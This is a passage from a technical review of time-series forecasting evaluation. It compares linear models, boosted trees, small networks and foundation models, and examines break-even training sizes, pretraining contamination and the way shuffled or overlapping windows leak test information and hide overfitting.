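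Many papers still give every model a look-back window of 96 steps, which can be a handicap for linear models. *vLinear* (Yue, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this setting and reported an error on Electricity of 0.212 for DLinear and 0.178 for iTransformer, a Transformer. *Channel Dependence, Limited Lookback Windows, and the Simplicity of Datasets* (Abdelmalak, Madhusudhanan and colleagues, 2025) chose the window separately for each model on validation data, and the ranking reversed, with errors of 0.162 for DLinear and 0.220 for iTransformer. The two papers must also differ in other ways, because choosing from more window lengths should not have raised iTransformer's error.

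Even with tuned windows, the linear model DLinear ranked below PatchTST overall. Among ten model variants on seven data sets, PatchTST had an average rank of 2.14 and DLinear 5.43. DLinear's error was within 2 percent of PatchTST's on ETTh1, ETTm1 and Electricity, but 10 percent higher on Traffic and 39 percent higher on ETTh2.

DLinear's result on ETTh2 is weak evidence about what linear models can do. Its average error there was 0.507, while the full linear map in the ridge regression test had errors of 0.271 at the shortest horizon and 0.384 at the longest, and DLinear can represent any map of that kind. But DLinear does not subtract each window's mean, and researchers train it iteratively instead of solving for the best weights directly. Sun and colleagues found that their own network also needed mean-centring to do well on the ETT data, where the level drifts.

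A software bug also affects some published errors. Forecasting code usually processes the test windows in batches, and a setting inherited from Informer's code discards the last batch if it is incomplete. For ETTh1 with a 720-hour horizon, the four test months give 2,161 windows. Batches of 32 would lose 17 of them, and batches of 128 would lose 113, or 5 percent, so two researchers with identical forecasts could report different errors. When Ait Yahia and colleagues checked the official code of 16 models in September 2026, five repositories still dropped windows by default, not counting one that predates the bug report.

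Reported parameter counts are also inconsistent. For FITS, a linear model that keeps only low-frequency components, papers report from 462 to 133,600 parameters on Electricity, a 289-fold difference. The official code gives about 11,800 at the shorter horizon and 21,000 at the longer one. Some papers count a complex-valued weight as one parameter and others count it as two, some use separate weights for every channel, and the papers often do not state these choices. PhaseFormer's size on Traffic is uncertain by a factor of about 240, so its good result there is weak evidence that a tiny model suffices.

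Despite these problems, the models still differ greatly in size. TimeBase has 214 parameters on Electricity at the 96-hour horizon, according to both its code and the paper that reports its accuracy. Its average error was 0.167, compared with 0.169 for a PatchTST with about 1.4 million parameters.

### What small networks add

Sun and colleagues' feedforward network starts with a linear map of the look-back window and adds a few simple nonlinear layers. Its 19 wins in 28 comparisons, mentioned earlier, came with window lengths chosen on the test set. With lengths chosen on validation data, as a forecaster would have to choose them, it won 24. The average error of DUET, a large model, went from 1.1 percent above the network's to 2.8 percent above it. The network's lead evidently did not depend on using test data.

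Its errors can also be compared with those from the ridge regression test. The linear figure below is the folded map's error or the full map's error, whichever is lower. The network's figure comes from the version whose windows were chosen using validation data.

| Data set | Linear, 96 steps | Network, 96 steps | Linear, 720 steps | Network, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.371 | 0.350 | 0.426 | 0.436 |
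| ETTh2 | 0.271 | 0.282 | 0.383 | 0.406 |
| ETTm1 | 0.307 | 0.279 | 0.415 | 0.396 |
| ETTm2 | 0.162 | 0.157 | 0.351 | 0.349 |
| Electricity | 0.133 | 0.126 | 0.203 | 0.190 |
| Traffic | 0.385 | 0.348 | 0.449 | 0.431 |

The network was more accurate in nine of the twelve cases, by 0.5 to 9.5 percent, and less accurate in three, by 2 to 6 percent. The comparison is rough, because the linear maps always used 720 steps of input while the network could use up to 1,344, but it indicates that nonlinearity improves accuracy on these benchmarks by a few percent. The three cases where the network was less accurate all used hourly ETT data, which has seven channels and a year of training data. The network was more accurate in every case on Electricity and Traffic, which have hundreds of channels.

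Nonlinear models have a much larger lead on other data. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,290 records of computer traffic from the payment company Alipay. Crossformer, a Transformer with about one million parameters, had a mean absolute error of 0.279, compared with 0.369 for DLinear, 0.675 for the seasonal naive forecast and 0.695 for exponential smoothing. The paper lists DLinear under "deep learning", so its average for deep models includes a shallow one that did considerably worse than the rest.

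The choice of series may explain much of the difference. Xue and colleagues drew roughly equal numbers of series with strong and weak trends, strong and weak seasonality, and high and low predictability. They found that about two thirds or more of the series in a widely used collection, which includes ETT, Electricity, Traffic and Weather, had a weak trend, strong seasonality and high predictability. Folding is designed for this kind of series.

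Abdelmalak and colleagues simulated six chaotic systems, such as a double pendulum, in which the channels influence each other. DLinear was the worst of the ten variants on five of the six systems, with errors 45 to 118 percent above Crossformer's. This was expected, because the systems are nonlinear by construction and DLinear forecasts each channel separately. Still, the result shows that a few hundred weights suffice on the standard benchmarks partly because those benchmarks are easy to describe with linear maps.

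### Long records, few years

The standard data sets have many rows but cover little time. Weather spans 366 days, ETT about two years, Traffic two years and Electricity three. Models train on only part of each data set, for example 12 months of ETT, about 256 days of Weather and 767 days of Electricity. This is plenty for learning a daily pattern, but it includes at most two examples of a yearly cycle, and a look-back window of 720 hours is too short to reach the same season of the previous year anyway. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence of how many parameters a daily pattern needs, but they offer little guidance on which model to choose when the record has few cycles of the pattern that matters.

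Researchers have to cut the training set to learn about scarcity from such data. Yue and colleagues trained their model vLinear on 5 to 100 percent of the training data, with 96 steps of input and 96 of output, and found it more accurate than its competitors at every share. Despite its name, vLinear contains nonlinear layers, and it has 1.0 to 5.7 million parameters. The result suggests that a network of that size can keep up with its competitors when most of the training data is removed. But 5 percent of a data set with hundreds of channels is still a lot of rows, and the test only compares current forecasters, so it does not show that vLinear would beat exponential smoothing or a folded map.

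The same paper includes some data sets that are short to begin with, and the results on these vary. On 335 days of COVID-19 data, vLinear's mean squared error was 4.83 and DLinear's was 8.28. On 531 months of unemployment data, DLinear had the lower squared error (0.565 against 0.655), but vLinear had the lower absolute error. On 966 weeks of influenza data, DLinear's error was about twice vLinear's (2.74 against 1.39). Much of that gap may again come from drifting levels. Sun and colleagues fitted mean-centred linear models, one per channel, to the same influenza series, and the average error was only 8 percent above their network's and 6 percent below iTransformer's.

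Xue and colleagues measured how Crossformer's accuracy depends on the amount of training data. Its mean absolute error fell from 0.725 with 10,000 values, which a five-channel hourly record yields in about 83 days, to 0.248 with 100 million. With 10,000 values, its error was higher than the seasonal naive forecast's 0.675 in the main comparison, although the two figures may come from different test settings. The experiment included no shallow model, so it does not show how much data Crossformer needs to overtake one. But Crossformer's large lead over DLinear clearly depends on a large training set.

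Ait Yahia and colleagues did not shorten the training data, although folding should help most on short records. For the 90-day electricity record, a map from the last seven days to the next one has 168 × 24 = 4,032 weights, and a daily fold reduces them to 7. By the formula for estimation error, the smaller map has a much lower error of this kind. But the smaller map cannot use a surge in demand at eleven in the evening to raise its forecast for midnight.

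## Does training on other series change the answer?

A network trained from scratch on a short record has to learn everything from it, including patterns that thousands of other series share. A forecaster with 90 days of data from a new electricity meter can borrow data from elsewhere in three ways:

- Pooling fits one model, with a single set of parameters, to the new meter and many others. It assumes that one function can describe them all.
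- Transfer trains a network on a long record from a similar site and then continues the training on the 90 days. It assumes that inputs such as temperature affect demand in much the same way at both sites.
- Zero-shot forecasting gives the 90 days to a foundation model, which extends the series without any change to its parameters. It assumes that the pretraining data contained patterns like those of the new meter, and that 90 days are enough to show which of them apply.

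### When pooling helps

Pooling series reduces variance because the model learns from more data, but it adds bias if the series differ. Suppose many series each follow a first-order autoregression with a noise variance of 1, half of them with a coefficient of 0.6 and half with 0.4. A single regression on all of them gives a coefficient of about 0.51, which is wrong for every series and adds 0.0135 to the average squared error. A separate regression for each series adds about 1/n, where n is the length of the series, so pooling is better up to about 74 observations. With coefficients of 0.8 and 0.2, pooling adds 0.136, so separate regressions are better from about eight observations.

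A flexible pooled model can avoid some of this bias by using the look-back window to tell the groups apart. For example, a series with a coefficient of 0.8 stays above or below its average for longer than one with 0.2. Montero-Manso and Hyndman proved in 2020 that for any set of series, even unrelated ones, some pooled model is at least as accurate as separate models. The proof does not show how to find that model from limited data.

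Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020), in *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, studied this question with simulated data. They generated series from five processes, two linear and three nonlinear, and varied the number of series, their length and how much they differed from one another. In one set-up, they cut a long series into equal pieces and forecast the end of the last piece. A separate model could learn only from that piece, while a pooled model could learn from all of them.

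Pooled recurrent networks and boosted trees were competitive when the series were short, when the series differed from each other, and when the forecaster knew little about their patterns in advance. Pooled linear regression was less promising in these cases because it assumes one linear relation for all the series. Pooling therefore favours flexible models, including both boosted trees and neural networks. It can still do harm when one series behaves differently from the rest, as at the dam in the Limpopo basin.

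### Transfer between two solar sites

Abdullah and Faruk (2026), in *Transfer Learning with Conformalized Quantile Regression for Solar PV Forecasting*, pretrained an LSTM on 148,537 hourly records (about 17 years) from a solar installation in Alice Springs, Australia. They then continued training all its layers on one or three months of data from a rooftop system near Dhaka, Bangladesh. For comparison, they trained other LSTMs on the Dhaka months alone. To imitate power cuts, they randomly deleted some training hours, including about a third of those in the afternoon. They tested the models on December 2023 and measured skill against a baseline that repeated the output from 24 hours earlier.

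| Dhaka training data | RMSE from scratch (kW) | Skill from scratch | RMSE with transfer (kW) | Skill with transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.659 | −0.033 | 0.503 | +0.212 |
| 3 months | 0.488 | +0.235 | 0.421 | +0.341 |

With one month of data from Dhaka, the LSTM trained from scratch was slightly worse than copying the previous day. Transfer from 17 years of Alice Springs data reduced its error by 24 percent with one month of Dhaka data and by 14 percent with three. Two more months of Dhaka data helped slightly more than transfer did, since the LSTM trained from scratch on three months was more accurate than the transferred one with one month.

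Abdullah and Faruk simulated the Dhaka system, calculating its output from weather records with a physical model of a solar panel. The LSTM's inputs were sunlight, temperature and the time of day, so it mainly had to learn how sunlight becomes power, which works in much the same way in Australia. Real roofs also have shade, dust and faults, which could make transfer less effective. The study did not test a shallow model, such as a linear regression of output on sunlight, which has two coefficients and might have needed less than a month of data.

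In the London household study, by contrast, pretraining was not enough to beat a forecast that repeated last week's demand on records of up to six months.

### The break-even study

Foundation models extend transfer by training on a large mixture of sources. Chronos, for instance, rescales a series, rounds each value to one of a fixed set of levels, and predicts the next level as a language model predicts the next word. Many others cut the series into short runs of values and predict future values directly.

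Jerome and Simon (2026), in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?*, measured how much training data classical methods need to overtake foundation models. They used 30 public data sets, ranging in length from 44 quarterly values to 527,040 one-minute readings from wind farms. The six foundation models came from the Chronos-Bolt, Moirai and Lag-Llama families and had between 2.4 million and 311 million parameters. The four classical methods were the seasonal naive forecast, automatic exponential smoothing (ETS), automatic ARIMA, and boosted trees.

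Jerome and Simon used the first 60 percent of each series for training and the last 20 percent for testing, and trained no model on the 20 percent in between. They trained the classical methods on the most recent 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 percent of the training part. The break-even point is the smallest training set with which at least one classical method matches or beats the best zero-shot model on MASE.

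Zero-shot models led at every training size on 16 data sets. Classical methods overtook them with at most 5 percent of the training data on six data sets, and with 20 percent or more on the other eight. These are some of the results:

| Data set | Training values | Best zero-shot MASE | Best classical MASE, all training data | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M4-Hourly | 420 | 0.738 | 0.996 (ARIMA) | none |
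| Influenza, weekly | 579 | 1.767 | 2.760 (ETS) | none |
| Electricity | 15,782 | 0.369 | 0.454 (seasonal naive) | none |
| US economic indicators, monthly | 436 | 0.638 | 0.594 (ETS) | 21 values |
| Exchange | 4,552 | 1.742 | 1.615 (seasonal naive) | 91 values |
| Wind farms | 316,224 | 0.269 | 0.230 (ARIMA) | 6,324 values |
| M3-Monthly | 49 | 2.061 | 0.602 (ARIMA) | 24 values |
| Hospital | 50 | 1.218 | 0.831 (ETS) | 25 values |
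| Sunspots | 44,354 | 0.661 | 0.683 (boosted trees) | 22,177 values |

On sunspots and one other data set, the zero-shot models regained the lead when the classical methods had all the training data. Counting these two and the 16 data sets without a break-even point, the zero-shot models led on 18 of 30 data sets at full training size. On three of the 16, their lead at that size was under 5 percent.

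Jerome and Simon classify a break-even point as early or late by the share of the training data needed to reach it, which can be misleading. M3-Monthly counts as late because ARIMA needed half of the training data to break even, but that was only 24 months. The wind farms count as early, although their break-even point came at 6,324 values.

The data sets with early break-even points were mostly smooth series, such as exchange rates, on which extending the latest values is difficult to beat. Beyond that, the outcome was hard to predict. A classifier that used series length, seasonality, noise and autocorrelation assigned 40 percent of the data sets to the right group, while always guessing "no break-even point" would have been right for 53 percent.

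### What the break-even points measure

The training fractions limited the data available to fit the classical methods, but not the history any model could use when forecasting. Chronos-Bolt used up to 2,048 past values and Moirai up to 512, however small the training set. On ETTh1, the 2 percent training set has 209 hours, and Chronos-Bolt could use almost ten times as many. The classical methods also forecast from the longer history, after estimating their parameters on the short training set.

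This design suits a forecaster who has a long history and wants to know how much of it to train on. It does not show which model is better for a meter installed last month, where the foundation model would also have only a month of input data. Jerome and Simon leave that test to future work.

Some of the classical methods could not benefit from larger training sets. ETS and ARIMA trained on at most the latest 200 values. On 13 of the 30 data sets, 2 percent of the training data is more than 200 values, so both methods had the same training data at every size. The seasonal naive forecast has nothing to train, so of these methods only the boosted trees could improve with more data.

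The seasonal cycle in ETS and ARIMA was also limited to 24 steps. ETTm1 and ETTm2 have 96 values a day, so neither method could represent the daily cycle directly, and the foundation models won on both data sets. The study did not tune the classical methods or include regularised linear regression, which did well on both in the ridge regression test described earlier. Stronger classical methods might have moved some break-even points earlier.

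Other break-even points are probably too high because the study fit classical methods only to training sets with at least 15 values and one full seasonal cycle. On 10 of the 14 data sets with a break-even point, a classical method won with the smallest training set that met this requirement. M3-Monthly is one of those 10, so ARIMA might have won there with fewer than 24 months.

The same requirement weakens the study's main recommendation, which is to start with a zero-shot model if the series has fewer than 700 training values and noticeable seasonality. Ten data sets qualify. On four of them, classical methods lost to the foundation models when trained on less than 20 percent of the data. On the other six, the study could not fit any classical method to such small training sets, so the foundation models had no competitor. A forecaster with ten months of data can still use persistence or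 simple exponential smoothing.

With all the training data, the foundation models did better on six of these ten data sets and classical methods did better on four. Jerome and Simon also chose the threshold of 700 after seeing the results, so that it would include the influenza series. The rule still needs to be tested on new data.

Finally, Jerome and Simon averaged each collection into a single series. They first selected up to 50 series, or up to 200 for one collection, cut them to the same length and standardised them. Averaging cancels much of the noise in the individual series, so it may change which method forecasts best. The M4 series are also not aligned in time, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, so averaging them can blur their seasonal patterns.

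This also left little data for testing. The M3-Monthly average has 83 months, so its test part has about 17, enough for only one forecast. ARIMA's very large advantage there, a MASE of 0.602 against 2.061, comes from that single forecast of an artificial series. M3-Quarterly, M4-Monthly and Hospital also had one test forecast each, so the recommendation is based on single forecasts for four of its ten data sets.

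### Fine-tuning on a short series

A forecaster can fine-tune a foundation model, continuing its training on the target series, instead of using it zero-shot. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a form of fine-tuning that keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to some of the weight matrices. At rank 8, the setting in the break-even study, LoRA trains 2 × 8 × 512 = 8,192 new parameters for a 512 × 512 matrix, while changing the whole matrix would train 262,144.

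Jerome and Simon applied LoRA to the Chronos-Bolt and Moirai models. With all the training data, it improved on the best zero-shot model by more than 5 percent on three data sets and was more than 5 percent worse on 11. The largest losses were on short series:

| Data set | Training values | Increase in MASE with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| M4-Weekly | 227 | 52% |
| M4-Monthly | 46 | 51% |
| M3-Quarterly | 26 | 28% |
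| Tourism, monthly | 145 | 23% |
| M4-Hourly | 420 | 15% |
| Ride-sharing, hourly | 197 | 10% |

Changing all the weights was even riskier. With small training sets, the largest Moirai model reached a MASE above 20 on the Hospital dataset, compared with 1.22 for the best zero-shot forecast.

Overfitting is a likely cause, but the training procedure may have contributed. LoRA ran for between 50 and 300 steps, depending on the length of the series, with the same learning rate on every data set and no validation set to decide when to stop. On M4-Weekly, 50 steps raised the MASE from 0.509 to 0.772. Fewer steps or a lower learning rate might have increased the error less, but choosing them requires validation data.

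The solar study does not contradict this result. Its LSTM was pretrained on a single closely related task, and the study compared this approach with training from scratch. Abdullah and Faruk did not report how well the Alice Springs network would have done in Dhaka without fine-tuning.

### Test data that the models may have seen

A foundation model's score is too favourable if its pretraining data included the test series. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, call this direct leakage. In indirect leakage, the pretraining data includes closely related series, such as another sensor's record of the same storm.

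Jerome and Simon do not report whether their 30 data sets were in the models' pretraining data. Overlap is likely, since many of the data sets come from the M competitions and the Monash archive, a public collection that developers often use for pretraining. Because the series were averaged, the models had probably not seen the exact test series, but they may have seen its components. Some of the 16 wins may therefore involve data seen in pretraining, but the number can't be determined from the study.

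Such overlap has occurred elsewhere. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes an hourly traffic data set that appears to have been in both the pretraining data and the reported test results of TimesFM, Google's foundation model. *TS-ICL* (Le Naour, Nabil and Petralia, 2026) left TimesFM 2.5 and Moirai 2 out of a comparison because of substantial leakage between their pretraining data and the benchmark.

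Yang and colleagues estimated how much direct leakage could help. They matched 299 stretches of US rain-gauge data, value by value, to the published training files of Chronos, and compared them with 300 stretches from nearby gauges that were not in the files. Chronos did slightly worse on the stretches it had trained on. After adjusting for how difficult the stretches were to forecast, they concluded that any advantage from having seen the data was below about 6 percent of the model's training loss.

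This limit is reassuring for one model family and one variable, but it does not apply to every benchmark. Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos was pretrained on each day of these records only about once. When they added exact copies of series to the training data of six models, five began to forecast the copied series measurably better after 8 to 80 exposures, while a Moirai model showed no effect even after 320. Training a model on a small data set dozens of times could therefore raise the model's score more. Yang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which adding correlated series to the training data of a small Transformer changed its error by about 12 percent on average.

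### Forecasts of data newer than the models

Researchers can rule out direct leakage by testing on observations from after a model's release. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, did this with 13 forecasters and seven groups of series. All the forecasts began on 1 January 2026, and every pretrained model was older than that. The table shows the lowest average MASE of each kind of model:

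| Group | Classical | Trained on the group | Pretrained, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 0.928 | 0.870 | 0.689 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 1.499 | 1.202 | 1.073 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 0.746 | 0.786 | 0.620 |
| Weather, hourly | 1.191 | 1.093 | 1.043 |
| Air quality, hourly | 1.024 | 0.903 | 0.895 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 1.045 | 1.227 | 1.155 |
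| Exchange rates, daily | 2.405 | 2.539 | 2.390 |

Pretrained models performed best on five groups. Theta ranked first on electricity, but its lead over the best pretrained models was not statistically significant. No method was significantly better than any other on exchange rates. N-BEATS, a network trained on each group's own series, was within 5 percent of the best pretrained model on weather and within 1 percent on air quality. Pretraining on other domains may therefore add little when plenty of related series are available.

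The largest gains were on Wikipedia page views, which TimesFM's developers describe as the bulk of its pretraining data. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places ahead of the Chronos models on these series, compared with 0.09 places elsewhere. Moghadasi and Ghaderi conclude that new test data rules out memorised values but not familiarity with a type of series. Familiarity could explain the larger lead on page views, but so could a model design that happened to suit sudden bursts of attention. Familiarity helps a forecaster if the new series resembles the pretraining data, but it makes the score a poor guide to performance on other kinds of data.

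Using a single starting date also limits the test. The hourly forecasts cover 48 hours, so the weather, air quality and electricity results all come from the first two days of January, one of which was a public holiday. The 46 electricity series share that holiday, so they provide much less evidence than 46 independent tests would.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, avoid the single date by collecting forecasts continuously, before the outcomes exist. They tested eight foundation models and four classical methods for about a month in mid-2026. Seven of the foundation models had better average RMSE ranks across ten data sets than every classical method. TimesFM 2.5 ranked first, but the eighth foundation model, Toto, ranked last. TimesFM did much worse on a score for the whole range of predicted outcomes, where ARIMA and the other classical methods ranked close to it or better.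 The four classical methods included neither regularised regression nor boosted trees.

### Energy data and electricity prices

*FETS Benchmark* (Obermeier, Pruckner and colleagues, 2026) compared foundation models with boosted trees and random forests on 54 energy data sets. It measured error as RMSE divided by the average size of the observed values. Chronos-2, a foundation model, had the lowest median error, 0.472, when it received weather forecasts and calendar information as well as past values. The median error was 0.611 for XGBoost's boosted trees and 0.696 for the random forest. The tree models trained on each data set's full history, while Chronos-2 took at most 8,000 values as input, or 83 days of quarter-hourly data.

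This is strong evidence that deep models don't need a long local record, since one with less local data beat tuned tree models with more. It is weaker evidence about shallow models, because the study didn't test linear regression, exponential smoothing or seasonal naive forecasts. The main version of XGBoost also predicted one step at a time for up to 288 steps. A version that predicted all the steps at once ranked somewhat better, but still well behind Chronos-2.

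Foundation models did less well against specialised models of electricity prices. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, tested nine of them on day-ahead prices from 2021 to 2025. The benchmarks were LEAR, the regularised linear model from the earlier price studies, and a neural network with two hidden layers designed for this task. Some of the mean absolute errors, in euros per megawatt-hour, were:

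| Model | Germany | Poland | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 12.59 | 13.25 | 11.18 |
| Chronos-2 | 16.13 | 14.76 | 12.94 |
| Chronos-2, synthetic pretraining data only | 15.77 | 14.61 | 13.23 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 18.79 | 16.82 | 13.88 |
| Moirai 2 | 21.84 | 18.21 | 15.33 |
| LEAR | 15.93 | 14.86 | 13.33 |
| Specialised neural network | 14.58 | 14.97 | 12.66 |

Only the TabPFN models beat both benchmarks in all three markets. TabPFN is a Transformer for tabular data, pretrained on artificial tables. At forecast time, it takes past rows of inputs and prices, along with the next day's inputs. The artificial tables contain no real electricity prices, so leakage from pretraining does not explain its success. The two versions of Chronos-2 also had similar errors, which suggests that real pretraining data gave little unfair advantage in this comparison.

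Part of the gap between models came from their inputs, because Moirai 2 could not use the published forecasts of demand and renewable generation that the benchmarks had. The study provides little evidence about short records, because TabPFN used about four years of daily rows for each forecast. It shows that pretraining can help even when a specialised network is trained on the same four years.

### Zero-shot forecasts from a few days of data

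*Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas, 2026), a small study, comes closer to the situation of a new meter. One of its data sets is 17 months of hourly electricity demand in Poland from 2024 and 2025, which the researchers chose because it was recent enough to be outside the models' known pretraining data. Chronos-2's sMAPE for the next 24 hours was 6.7 percent when it read only the previous five days and 4.4 percent when it read 26 days. A zero-shot model can therefore produce a usable forecast within a week, but more local data still improves it considerably.

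Gaps in the record also affect accuracy. Le Naour and colleagues deleted values at random from the look-back windows of 100 forecasting tasks. Chronos-2's MASE rose from 1.62 with complete data to 2.16 with 30 percent missing and 2.54 with 70 percent missing, slightly worse than the 2.48 of a seasonal naive forecast from complete data. Their own model, designed for irregular records, had a MASE of 2.16 with 70 percent missing.

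Michael and colleagues' comparison with simpler methods is less useful. For the next 12 hours of Polish demand, the best foundation models had an sMAPE of just under 4 percent, compared with 14 percent for ARIMA. But the ARIMA model's form was fixed rather than chosen for the data, and the study did not include the seasonal naive forecast. Demand has a strong daily cycle, so simply copying the previous day might have given an error much closer to that of the foundation models.

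## How does a leaky split hide overfitting?

A foundation model may have seen the test series during pretraining. A model trained from scratch can also learn from test values if the forecaster splits the data carelessly. Such a split hides overfitting because the chance patterns that the model fitted in training recur in the test set, so the test error stays low.

Information can leak across the split if the forecaster shuffles the rows before dividing them, cuts windows before separating the periods, or uses the whole series to compute scaling constants or choose inputs. A baseline can also use true values from inside the forecast window, which makes the other models look worse than they are.

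### Shuffled rows and overlapping windows

Machine learning researchers usually assign rows to the training and test sets at random. This is sound if the rows are independent, but in a time series, a random split puts the rows just before and after a test row into the training set.

Suppose a forecaster shuffles the 1,969 windows of the 90-day electricity record and uses 80 percent of them for training. The chance that both neighbours of a test window are also test windows is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. The other 96 percent of test windows have a training window that starts an hour earlier or later.

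Such neighbours are nearly copies of each other. Let windows of length L start s steps apart. The first covers points 1 to L and the next covers points s + 1 to s + L, so they share the L − s points from s + 1 to L. As a fraction of the window, the overlap is

(L − s) / L, for s ≤ L

When windows of length L start s time steps apart, two windows k positions apart share a fraction (L − ks)/L of their values. The overlap is zero once ks reaches L. If each training pair also contains H target values, L + H replaces L in the formula. In the electricity record, the overlap between neighbors is 191/192, or 99.5 percent.

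Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, report an even larger overlap. They trained LSTMs to recognise where in an old silver mine a person was walking, using a smartphone's measurements of small distortions in the Earth's magnetic field. The phones recorded 50 values a second, and the longest windows had 700 values, or 14 seconds. With a step of one value, neighbouring windows of this length shared 699 of their 700 values, or 99.86 percent.

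The researchers trained 112 versions of the model with each of three splits. They measured precision, the share of a location's predictions that were correct, averaged over all locations. Median precision was 0.992 with shuffled windows, 0.797 when the test data came from a phone that was not in the training data, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new. These differences reflect more than leakage, because phones have different sensors and people carry them differently.

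Changing the step between windows tests this more directly. On shuffled windows, raising the step from 2 to 100 values reduced the overlap and lowered precision by a median of 0.256 across 14 matched pairs of models. However, it also cut the number of training windows to about a fiftieth, which must account for some of the drop in precision.

The shuffled split was also a poor guide to which version to use. Among the 83 versions that scored above 0.95 on shuffled windows, those with higher scores tended to do worse on a new phone (a rank correlation of −0.56) and with a new person (−0.65). Adding the phone's tilt and heading to the three components of the magnetic field improved precision on shuffled windows but reduced it on a new phone or with a new person. This is probably because a phone's exact angle identifies a particular moment in a particular recording, which helps only if the training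 set contains windows from just before or after that moment. The task was classification, so the sizes of these effects do not carry over to forecasting, but overlapping windows create near-duplicates in both.

### Why flexible models gain more from near-duplicates

Let the target be yₜ = f(xₜ) + uₜ, where f is the relation that holds in general and uₜ is the effect of one-off events, such as an unusually busy afternoon. The term uₜ has variance σ² and correlation ρ between neighbouring rows. A rigid model that matches f exactly has an expected squared error of σ², both on shuffled test rows and on new data.

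Now take a model so flexible that it reproduces every training value, and suppose that for a new row it copies the target of the most similar training row. On a shuffled test set, that row is usually a neighbour in time with almost the same inputs. The error is then the difference between two neighbouring accidents, and its expected square is

2σ²(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.99, the copying model's expected squared error on a shuffled split is 0.02σ², a fiftieth of the correct model's. On data from a later period, the most similar training row has an unrelated accident, so the copying model's expected squared error is 2σ², twice the correct model's. A shuffled split therefore gives the copying model the lower expected error whenever ρ is above 0.5, although that model is worse on new data for every value of ρ.

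A rigid model gains little from near-duplicates. In least squares with p coefficients and n rows, a training target's weight in its own fitted value averages p/n. With 30 coefficients and three million rows, that is 1/100,000. Even ten minutes of unusual values, or 600 rows at one per second, would barely change the fit. A random forest comes much closer to copying its training targets if its trees can grow until each final group contains only a few rows.

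### Millions of records from one ship

*Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models* (Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on fuel records from a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker. Sensors on the ship took a reading every second between August 2024 and June 2025. Removing manoeuvres, slow sailing and faulty readings left 3.89 million records of steady cruising, which amount to only 45 days of sailing.

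The models estimated the fuel flow at each second from the ship's speed, its draft (the depth of the hull below the waterline), and the wind and waves in that same second. They used no past values, so the rows did not overlap. Neighbouring rows were still nearly identical, because a cruising ship and the sea around it change little in a second.

Chittamuru and colleagues trained six models with default settings on 80 percent of the records and tested them on the rest, first with a random split and then in time order. They also fitted a physical formula to the time-ordered training data:

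fuel flow = a × speed³ + c × draft + b

Speed is cubed because water resistance grows roughly with the square of speed, and power is resistance times speed. The table reports R² (the same as the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency) and RMSE in litres per hour.

| Model | Test R², random split | Test R², time order | RMSE, random split | RMSE, time order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.99 | −0.36 | 17.4 | 187.8 |
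| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.98 | −0.10 | 23.1 | 169.0 |
| Linear regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |
| Ridge regression | 0.80 | 0.84 | 77.2 | 65.0 |
| LASSO | 0.79 | 0.82 | 79.1 | 68.4 |
| Elastic net (ridge and LASSO penalties combined) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 92.8 | 85.8 |
| Physical formula, three coefficients | not reported | 0.71 | not reported | 86.1 |

On the random split, the two tree models looked far better than the linear ones. When the data was split in time order, both tree models did worse than a constant forecast equal to the test period's average fuel flow. The linear models were slightly more accurate than on the random split, so the later period was not hard to predict in general.

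On the random split, XGBoost's R² was 0.982 on both the training and the test data, so the overfitting did not show up as a gap between the two scores. On the time-ordered split, its training R² was 0.984 and its test R² was −0.10. Repeating the random split with ten new shuffles did not expose the problem either. The standard deviation of each model's test RMSE was at most 0.08 litres per hour, because every shuffle leaked in the same way.

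Leakage explains only part of the fall. The ship's draft stayed at 5.995 metres throughout the test period but took several values in the training data. Draft was among the three most important inputs for both tree models, so a large part of what they had learned could not distinguish one test row from another. The trees also could not predict beyond the range of their training data, which probably contributed to the fall.

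XGBoost's default settings made its result worse. Chittamuru and colleagues later tuned XGBoost with three validation schemes that kept the records in order, and its test R² was −0.004, 0.33 or 0.69, depending on the scheme. The best score is close to the physical formula's 0.71 but well below linear regression's. Much of XGBoost's failure was therefore avoidable, but a forecaster who saw 0.98 on a random split would have had no reason to look for better settings.

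Ridge regression had a lower squared error than both tree models in all 18 comparisons of tuned versions across three sets of inputs. But all the comparisons shared one test period, with about nine days of cruising and a single draft, so the ranking of linear models and trees could differ on another ship or in another year. The study shows how a random split can mislead about flexible models, but it tested no neural networks, so it does not measure the effect on deep ones.

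Random splits are common in this field. Chittamuru and colleagues list 11 earlier studies of ship fuel or power that used frequent sensor readings, and eight of them used only random splits. One of the eight reported an R² of 0.998 for XGBoost on 4.4 days of data with one reading per second.

### Windows cut before the split

Even forecasters who keep the data in time order often cut the whole series into windows before splitting it. In *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, Albelali and Ahmed (2025) compared this "leaky" order with a "clean" one, splitting the series first and then cutting windows within each part. They trained an LSTM with 64 units on 1,462 daily temperatures and repeated each run ten times.

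They used three kinds of validation. Two were single splits in time order, one into training and test data (80/20) and the other into training, validation and test data (70/10/20). The third was ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other nine. The table shows the percentage by which the RMSE was lower with leaky windows than with clean ones. A negative number means that it was higher.

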